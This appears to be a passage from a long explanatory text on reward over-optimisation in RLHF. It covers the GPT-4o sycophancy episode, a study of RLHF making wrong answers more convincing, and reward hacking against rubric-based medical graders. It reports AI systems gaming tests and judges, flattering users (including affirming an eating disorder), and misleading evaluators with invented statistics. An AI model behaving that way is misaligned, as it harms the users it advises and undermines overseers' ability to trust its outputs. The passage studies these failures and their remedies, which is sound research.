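Random error in the proxy does not explain the fall, because it would only make true quality rise more slowly than the proxy's score. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, and that quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A reply that scores 3 points above average on the proxy will then be, on average, 1.5 points above average in true quality, because noise accounts for half of its lead.

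Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from replies unlike any in the comparisons. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model will learn to favour length, and optimisation will produce answers far longer than any that people compared. They had seen models write very long answers when a short one would have been better. If they are right, over-optimisation should be milder with larger reward models, which generalise better, and β did fall steadily as the reward models grew.

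Gao and colleagues used Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects, which includes two more. One is mistaking a correlation for a cause. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. The other occurs when the system deliberately manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. Some coding agents now write special cases to pass tests, so the warning applies to current systems.

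### More data and fresh data

More comparisons improve the proxy, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived how much true quality can improve when a reward model learns from M comparisons and the optimised model may drift by a KL divergence of at most K. The attainable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K).

Raising K, the limit on drift, can improve quality until K reaches log M. Beyond that point, the data supports no further gain, and the extra drift risks over-optimisation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, from 6.9 to 13.8. A developer could then allow twice the KL divergence, but the attainable gain would rise by only 41%.

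Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Quality clearly grew much more slowly than M or √M. The evidence for the exact formula is weaker, since for the smallest proxy √log M explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%. The researchers also used the gold scores to pick the best stopping point for each proxy, which a developer without a gold model cannot do.

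Fresh comparisons help more than this formula suggests, because they cover the new kinds of reply that optimisation produces. Gao and colleagues calculated that if a developer splits a distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by βd log k, provided α and β stay the same. Using two rounds instead of one adds 0.69βd, but using four instead of three adds only 0.29βd.

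Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with small models and found a similar pattern. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank each time, the improvements levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones.

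Wolf and colleagues also found that when they started each round from the previous round's model, the model never recovered from early over-optimisation, even with a new reward model. Starting every round from the original model was more reliable, but it discarded what the model had learned in earlier rounds.

### Several judges

Another remedy is to average several reward models, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. This works to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for the variance of the average error of m judges, each with error variance σ² and an average correlation ρ between their errors:

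σ² × (1/m + ρ(m − 1)/m).

For five judges with ρ = 0.5, the variance of their average is 0.6σ². Adding more judges can't bring it below 0.5σ², which is the variance two independent judges would give.

Comparing the judges with each other does not reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates long replies by one point, the scores are exactly what they would be if long replies were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores can distinguish these cases without outside information about quality. The programs written by Knight and Leveson's students also failed together, but the experimenters had a thoroughly tested program to compare them with.

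### Limits on drift

Developers also limit how far training can move the model, usually by subtracting a KL divergence penalty from the reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls such a limit a "last-resort hedge" because it reduces the damage a bad proxy can do but does not improve the proxy.

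The limit can also fail when the proxy is badly wrong about a few rare replies. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) cites such a result by Kwa and colleagues. Suppose the original model gives some useless reply once in a million times, and the proxy overrates it by 10,000 points. If training makes that reply appear once in a thousand times, the average proxy score rises by about 10 points, but the KL divergence is only 0.006, which almost any limit would allow.

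A KL limit can also be too strict. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that an ordinary proxy reward model needed the limit to avoid over-optimisation, but with a pessimistic one, which errs on the low side, the limit mostly excluded good replies. This result supports putting the caution into the reward model, where it can apply only to doubtful replies.

### Where the gold score comes from

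All these curves measure the proxy's errors against a gold model's scores, a reference that real tasks lack. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want, and they cite the grasping hand as an example of such a difference. A gold model trained on clips from that camera would have scored the fake grasp as a success.

In a simulation, experimenters can know the truth without a learned model. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm choose among up to 75 actions at a time. A program predicted the result of each action and scored it for progress and safety. The researchers deliberately added errors to these predictions, but the arm acted in an accurate simulator.

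Across 60 tasks, choosing among 75 actions instead of taking the first one raised the share of runs that finished safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% when the predictions were accurate. So even a flawed J helped on average. But on a group of tasks with safety rules about people, with one kind of error, safe completions fell from 82% to 70% as the number of candidates grew from 30 to 75. Khattar and colleagues chose that group because it showed the effect, and each figure comes from only 50 runs. A test in which they discarded every action predicted to be unsafe gives stronger evidence. At the same set of decisions, the program chose an unsafe action 95 times with five candidates and 161 times with 75, because the larger search found more unsafe actions that it had wrongly predicted to be safe.

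Nobody has an accurate simulator for creative writing. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a gold model on pairs of stories from Reddit, counting the story with more votes as the better one. The gold model agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They used its labels to train smaller judges, then used those judges to train language models to write.

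Some of the judges reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human stories, but the verdict-only judges trained the writer that the gold model rated higher in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge had learned by different methods, so the reasoning may not be the cause. Even so, a judge's accuracy on ordinary stories was a poor guide to its value in training. Raychev and colleagues also tested five limits on drift. The loosest gave the best results, though results did not improve each time the limit was loosened.

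These results all hold by the gold model's standard. A different, larger model compared 80 pairs of stories by the two sets of writers and chose the verdict-only side 42 times, little better than chance. The researchers also found that 94% of the stories one of the winning writers produced at its peak began with the same line. Someone who used that model repeatedly would soon notice the repetition, but a judge that sees only two stories at a time cannot.

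## GPT-4o in April 2025: training on users' approval

Unlike the people who compared Hopper's backflips, people who rate ChatGPT's replies often have a stake in what they are rating, because the replies concern their own ideas, health or quarrels. In April 2025 OpenAI added its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward in training GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI withdrew the new version within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which AI researchers call sycophancy.

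Excessive compliments were the milder part of the problem. The model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Bloomberg reported a test in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

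### What changed in the update

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including whether a reply is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. The April update combined separate changes to memory, the use of feedback and the freshness of the data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

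Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 7 on the primary signal and 5 on users' clicks, while a flattering reply scores 5 on the primary signal and 8 on clicks. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the frank reply wins by 6.6 to 5.6. At 50%, the flattering reply wins by 6.5 to 6.0. With these scores fixed, the order reverses when the primary signal's weight falls below 60%.

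OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment. Neither of its two accounts describes retraining the model without the clicks, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy the clicks caused. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the earlier, shorter account, attributes the mistake to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

### Why OpenAI released it

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. OpenAI's Model Spec, its written description of how its models should behave, rightly discourages sycophancy, but none of the release tests measured it.

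The A/B test could not make up for this, because OpenAI judged the results by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to earn thumbs-up will tend to do well in a test that counts them. Checking the training this way was rather like using a pseudo-oracle that shares the original program's mistakes.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model at length. Some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their unease against good test results and released the model because the trial users liked it, a decision it later called wrong. The testers were right, but we can't tell from one case how often such unease is a false alarm.

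OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to treating behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when the A/B results are good. It also planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

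### Mistaken now, or sorry later

A click records how a user feels when they read a reply, but most of the benefit or harm comes later. Clicks can be misleading in two ways, which need different remedies.

In the first, the judge has the facts wrong. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution. A chatbot falsely says that a certain television has it, and the shopper gives the chatbot a high rating. The shopper would have given a low rating straight away if told the truth.

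In the second case, the judge may know every relevant fact. Suppose a user has quarrelled with their sister and asks whether they were in the right. They want support at the time, and they rate a supportive reply highly. A month later, they may wish the reply had encouraged them to apologise. Their initial preference was real, but it differs from the one they endorse later.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found signs of both in more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. An AI classifier flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which users left moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs, as one would expect if they didn't know they were mistaken. Ratings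 were well below average where users had acted on Claude's words against their own values, for example by sending a message it had drafted and then regretting it.

The last result is partly a product of the method, since the classifier often recognised such cases by the regret users expressed. Anthropic also estimates that the potential for severe harm of this kind is rare, arising in between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject.

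### Training that made wrong answers convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. They used tasks with reference outputs so that they could compare people's verdicts with the truth. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

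True accuracy barely changed, but the evaluators approved more of the outputs.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on verdicts about such arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chat comparisons | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
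| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance. The trained model had learned to support wrong answers with consistent arguments and plausible invented statistics. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and they often passed every test the evaluators thought to write.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll went through the study's code and found serious weaknesses, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the question task, the training program cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were not given the passages at all, so training could reward only how good an argument sounded, not whether the answer was correct.

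Chandna and colleagues repeated the second row's training with full passages, a newer model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations, so nobody knows whether people would have found the corrected model's wrong answers more convincing.

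The percentages in the table are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. They are better evidence about training in which the judge cannot see what makes an answer right, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback. They doubt that the study shows much about feedback from annotators recruited by developers to compare replies.

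### What agreement does to users

The largest experiments on sycophancy concern personal advice, where questions seldom have a known correct answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The human baseline is 0% only because of this selection, and any one reader would presumably have sided with some of the writers. The models also endorsed 47% of a separate set of harmful or dishonest actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

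These models include GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3, so the scores do not show how sycophantic the leading models of late 2026 are.

In the most realistic of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved. On a seven-point scale, those with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than those with the disapproving one, and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's replies about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return. Some of them may have been in the right, since nobody heard the other side. But the effects were larger in two other experiments with invented conflicts in which the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong.

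The experiment cannot separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism, because the alternative was a disapproving chatbot. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking a side. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. Those with the sycophantic chatbot felt better after the conversations and found them more helpful. They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, but reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives, 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7. This result needs repeating, because the difference is small and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory.

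### Taking users at their word

Users give a thumbs-up to say what they want. A developer who trains a model to go against that feedback replaces their judgement with its own, on matters such as how much comfort a grieving person should get. Sharma and colleagues worry about the effects of approval, but they also warn that an AI system that substitutes its own values for a user's can disempower that user, however good the intentions. They accept that people may simply want to defer to an AI system on some matters.

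In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels and chose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, which are reasonable things to want. But nearly half chose one of the others, so no single default suits everyone. OpenAI made a similar point about its 500 million weekly users and promised them more control, including a choice of personalities.

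*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many ChatGPT users found its flattery irritating rather than harmful, though a few described becoming dependent on it. Users' complaints helped expose the flattery in the April update, which training on their clicks had helped cause. The mistake was less in using their feedback than in reducing it to one bit per reply.

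This defence is much weaker where the user is mistaken about the facts. A chatbot that refuses to invent an 8K television respects the shopper's wishes better than one that pleases them with a false claim. In the quarrel with the sister, a developer that insists on frankness does override a real preference. The developer could instead let users decide beforehand, when they are calmer, whether they want frank replies. That would still be the user's own choice, though people may not choose more wisely when they are calmer.

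### Asking later, and asking something else

Liang and colleagues proposed postponing the rating until the person knows how things turned out. Waiting for real outcomes is slow, so their method simulates them. A simulated shopper talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, another step determines whether the purchase meets the shopper's needs, and an evaluator then rates the conversation. Because the simulated outcome does not depend on the chatbot's sales talk, the chatbot cannot improve it by exaggerating, even if the simulation is sometimes wrong.

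Liang and colleagues used a language model as the evaluator during training and then tested the resulting chatbots on 200 people. A purchase that failed the shopper's requirement scored −1. Any other purchase scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8. Buying nothing scored 0.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
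|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings hardly differ between the two chatbots, so an A/B test based on them would have missed the difference. However, whether a television has 8K resolution is a fact, and the experimenters knew it in advance. The experiment is good evidence that delayed ratings help when a judge is mistaken, but it does not show that a program could simulate how someone will feel about a family quarrel a month later.

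Waiting may not be enough in personal matters anyway. In the three-week study, people kept rating the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful and felt increasingly understood by it. The possible harm appeared only when the researchers asked about the participants' social lives.

A more direct question about the chatbot itself may also help. In an experiment reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than less sycophantic ones. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would exceed one of a less sycophantic chatbot about 95% of the time. Without such a question, people can miss sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "honest". But the scale measures how sycophantic a chatbot seems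 to people, and a model trained to score low on it might learn to disagree without good reason.

Other remedies have less support. Cheng and colleagues found that neither making the replies less warm and human nor telling people that the advice came from an AI system reduced the replies' effect on people's judgement. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used it to choose the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to tempt a model into taking over the user's judgement. This did not much change the share of replies that did so, though selecting by raw approval would probably have been less safe.

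Cheng and colleagues also recommend testing models for sycophancy before release, as OpenAI decided to do after April 2025. A tester could use a metamorphic test, giving the model the same quarrel as told by each person, with the facts unchanged, and checking that it does not tell both of them that they were right.

Measuring effects on people's lives comes closer to V but takes far more work. A trial needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one in social satisfaction, and Ibrahim and colleagues' trial lasted three weeks. A company with hundreds of millions of users can run such a trial before a major release, but it cannot score each reply that way during training, so it will still need a quicker substitute for that.

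## Medical advice: grading against written criteria

Written criteria break the verdict on a reply into parts, so they record the reasons for it, while a thumbs-up records only that a user liked the reply. For HealthBench, a test of medical advice that OpenAI released in May 2025, physicians wrote a rubric for each of 5,000 health conversations. Each rubric lists what a good reply should or should not contain, with points for each item. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries took part, and that the rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria. A model grades the replies against the rubrics, so no physician has to read them and nobody needs a correct reply for comparison.

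### One graded reply

Suppose a user writes that her father takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. He fell and hit his head yesterday, has a headache today, and wants to know whether he can take ibuprofen. The chatbot answers that he should avoid ibuprofen because taking it with warfarin can cause bleeding. It recommends paracetamol and says he should see his doctor if the headache lasts more than a few days. The criteria and points in this table are invented, but the points use the same range as HealthBench's, from −10 to +10.

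| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to take him to an emergency department today | +10 | No |
| Advises against ibuprofen | +7 | Yes |
| Explains that warfarin makes bleeding in the brain more likely after a blow to the head | +6 | No |
| Lists warning signs such as confusion or vomiting | +4 | No |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Yes |
| Recommends a dose of ibuprofen | −9 | No |
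| Suggests that it is safe to wait a few days | −8 | Yes |

The score is the sum of the points for every criterion met, divided by the sum of the positive points:

(7 + 3 − 8) / (10 + 7 + 6 + 4 + 3) = 2/30, or 7%.

The reply answers the question correctly and still scores badly, because it misses the emergency. HealthBench averages such scores over all its conversations.

The points matter as much as the criteria. A reply that only sent the father to hospital would earn 10 points, and one that only warned against ibuprofen and listed the warning signs would earn 11. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes deriving criteria from clinical guidelines, objects that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for ranking one criterion above another.

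### Does the grader agree with physicians?

HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, decides only whether a reply meets each criterion, rather than how good the reply is. OpenAI checked its decisions against those of physicians who had judged the same replies against the same criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the physicians' 60,896 verdicts in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*.

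The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, most of which had two graders. Chance could produce much of the 77.5% agreement, because the physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. Two people who each marked 77% as met at random would agree 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²).

HealthBench uses macro-F1 to measure how well a model grader agrees with physicians. The F1 score for "met" is high only if most of the grader's "met" verdicts are right and it finds most of the criteria that were met. Macro-F1 averages this score with the one for "not met". A grader that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the physicians, who scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme of the conversation. On this task, the model agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other.

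That comparison is less reassuring if the grader's verdicts are used to train a model. The physicians' disagreements were scattered, and differences in leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. A single model that grades every reply will tend to repeat the same mistakes, and the model being trained can learn to exploit them.

Missing information was one cause of disagreement. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or left out something they needed, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained. No physician graded the same case twice, so some of the unexplained variation may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently.

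### Why physicians score badly

*HealthBench Professional*, OpenAI's 2026 successor to HealthBench, tests models on work that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, using rubrics that at least three physicians wrote and revised. It has 525 tasks, selected from 15,079 conversations, and physicians' replies score 43.7%, according to *MDIA* (2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 does better than physicians who had unlimited time and web access.

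A score of 43.7% could mean that the physicians gave poor advice, or that they left out things the rubrics reward. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria per case. Hospital physicians answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians graded the answers, which met only 34% of the criteria. Many of the physicians in the project were still in training, but they are unlikely to have got two-thirds of the medicine wrong. They probably wrote down less than the criteria asked for.

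All 11 models that Zheng and colleagues tested scored higher, between 39.6% and 52.1%, even though the model that graded them credited fewer criteria than physicians did. The models met 60.2% of the general criteria, such as clear communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8% of the criteria about the case's clinical content. A high rubric score is good evidence that a reply is thorough, but showing that a model gives better advice than physicians would require knowing what happened to the patients.

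### From a test to a training reward

Rubrics provide a training reward for tasks that can't be checked automatically, as mathematics and coding can. Usually, the model writes several replies to a question, often 16, and a judge model scores each one against the rubric. Training then makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If four replies score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so training pushes towards the 0.6 reply with a strength of (0.6 − 0.4)/0.14, or 1.4, and away from the 0.2 reply with the same strength. The other two have no effect because they score exactly the mean.

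Training takes many thousands of questions, and paying physicians to write a rubric for each would be expensive, so developers often have models write them. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) reproduces one from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-written rubrics. It is for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation, and a good answer would fit in a sentence. The rubric's 16 criteria require, among other things, a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two medical names for the injury that each appear at least twice, even though they also require a brief answer.

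Poor rubrics can be worse than none. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubric research, cites an experiment in which carelessly generated rubrics reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9% when it picked the better of two answers. In another study it cites, replacing machine-written rubrics with human ones improved leading models' accuracy on hard comparisons by an average of 27%.

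### Criteria for one case and principles for every case

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how an assistant should behave in general. Anthropic introduced this approach in 2022 with Constitutional AI, in which a model judges replies against a fixed list of written principles, and its judgments help train the assistant.

A principle such as "do not give false reassurance" covers the warfarin question and millions of others, including some that nobody foresaw. But a judge has to work out that here it means going to hospital today, and a judge that knew little about head injuries might approve the chatbot's reply. The physician who writes "tells the user to take him to an emergency department today" has already done that work, so the judge needs little more than the ability to read. However, such a specific criterion can't be reused for other questions.

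A principle also has no effect if nobody checks whether the assistant follows it, as OpenAI found with sycophancy in April 2025.

Developers can combine a constitution with specific criteria. One system that Yang and colleagues mention breaks a constitution down into specific questions about each reply. HealthBench has 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed more about criteria that call for a value judgement, but the wording explained only about 1% of the variation. All of these criteria are much narrower than a constitution's principles, so the result may not apply to those principles.

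### When the judge gives credit too easily

A model's rubric score can rise without its advice improving. The judge may credit criteria that the replies do not meet, which is called verifier failure. Or the judge may mark every criterion correctly while the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues separated these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026).

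They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions with rubrics from RubricHub. In each subject they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same replies against the same rubrics. The researchers then calculated what share of the criteria that the training judge had started to credit since the previous check, weighted by points, were rejected by all three panel models.

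| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end, about two-thirds of the new credit the weak judge gave in medicine was for things the whole panel said the replies did not do. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in the same way.

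The judges made three kinds of mistakes, in roughly equal numbers. They credited a criterion when the reply met only part of it, when the reply implied what was required without stating it, or when the reply said something merely related. For example, the chatbot's remark that taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause bleeding is related to the criterion about bleeding in the brain after a blow to the head. A judge that credited the criterion because of this remark would raise the score from 2/30 to 8/30. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, with almost the same proportion of each kind.

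A developer would have had little warning of this from an ordinary accuracy test. On a fixed set of replies marked by medical experts, the weak judge's macro-F1 was 0.763 and the strong judge's was 0.802. Someone who saw only those scores might reasonably have picked the weak judge, which is much cheaper to run.

The model's HealthBench scores confirmed the damage from training with the weak judge. The model scored 21.4% before training. With the weak judge it reached 29.3% after 200 steps but fell to 27.7% by step 450, while with the strong judge it reached 31.6%. The weak judge's own scores did not indicate that training should stop.

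Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that can be measured without the panel. When the untrained model was shown the medical rubrics before answering, it earned 75% of the available points by the panel's standard, compared with 25% without them. So it could already do most of what the criteria asked for, but could not predict what they would be. The researchers had the model write replies with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same replies without the rubric, relative to how likely it was with it. This relative likelihood rose as the model learned what good answers contain. In all four main training runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

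### When the rubric leaves something out

Under the strong judge, the training score and the panel's score rose together, so training seemed to have worked. The three panel members then compared the trained model's replies to 500 medical questions with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. The panel also rated the replies from 1 to 7 without the rubrics.

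| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that these rubrics give about 90% of their points for what a reply includes and only about 9% for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The trained model's replies were nearly three times as long and contained more false claims.

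The warfarin rubric has the same weakness. A reply that said only "Take him to an emergency department now, and don't give him ibuprofen" would score 20/30. A long reply that met all five positive criteria but added that skipping tonight's warfarin would remove the danger would score 30/30. That claim is false, because warfarin keeps working for days, but no criterion covers the claim. Training would favour the long reply even if the judge never made a mistake.

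The judges who worked without rubrics had written instructions that listed the first five qualities in the table. They were also told to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate reply to a longer one with several errors. The experiment therefore compares criteria written for each case with general criteria that penalise padding. The researchers had compared the panel with experts only on individual criteria, so they did not check whether physicians would have preferred the original model's replies. Still, a fall in factual correctness is hard to excuse in medical advice.

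The conflict was milder on HealthBench's questions, which have physicians' rubrics. Excluding ties, on 33% of these questions the panel preferred the trained model when grading with the rubric and the original model when grading without it, compared with 70% of the RubricHub questions. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that HealthBench gives more weight (22.5%) to avoiding errors and unwanted content. This cannot fully explain the difference, because the overall rating without rubrics also fell less on HealthBench's questions (by 0.24, compared with 1.02), and HealthBench's criteria were not used in that rating or in the training. Whether training on physicians' criteria would prevent the problem is still unknown.

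### Planting a bias in the judge

Models used as judges also have biases unrelated to the rubric. They tend to favour their own writing, and their verdicts can change with the order of the criteria or the labels on the scores. Chen and colleagues argue that these biases need different remedies, because rewriting the prompt won't stop a model from favouring its own writing, and changing the model won't remove an effect of the prompt's layout.

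In ordinary training such biases are mixed together, and nobody knows the true quality of the replies. Wang, Hao and colleagues (June 2026) therefore planted one bias at a time in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They scored each reply with an ordinary rubric judge and added a bonus of 0.5 if a second judge detected a certain feature. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the total and tracked the ordinary score separately. They tested four features on two sets of tasks, and the model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations. The table gives the training step at which the exploitation became clear.

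| Feature that earned the bonus | General instructions | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | not exploited | 68 |
| Praise for its own answer | 478 | 460 |
| A particular format | 301 | not exploited |

Wang and colleagues explain the timing by looking at the first 60 steps, when self-praise was less common in good replies than in bad ones. Training for quality therefore discouraged self-praise and delayed its discovery. The special words and the blessings were about equally common in good and bad replies. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on six runs.

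The harm depended on which bias was planted. The model scored 42.8% on HealthBench before training and 47.4% after training without a planted bias. Training with a bonus for certain words raised the score only to 44.4%, and training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1%.

The researchers also built an AI agent that reads training records and estimates when the exploitation began. The agent had access to the questions, rubrics, replies and total scores, but not the bonuses. The best version was off by 20 steps on average, while simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases. All six cases contained a planted bias that the model had exploited, so these results do not measure false alarms. A real bias may also be harder to notice than a fixed bonus for a single feature.

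### Dropping criteria at random

In August 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed a defence that needs little extra computation. At each training step, a program ignores a random share of the criteria. It ignores the same ones for every reply to a given question, so the scores remain comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion is then rewarded only some of the time, while a reply that is better in many ways still scores well.

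They trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested them on new questions with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for their largest model (8 billion parameters). The medical questions come from HealthBench's hard set.

| Training | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, all criteria | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, about half dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
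| Science, all criteria | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

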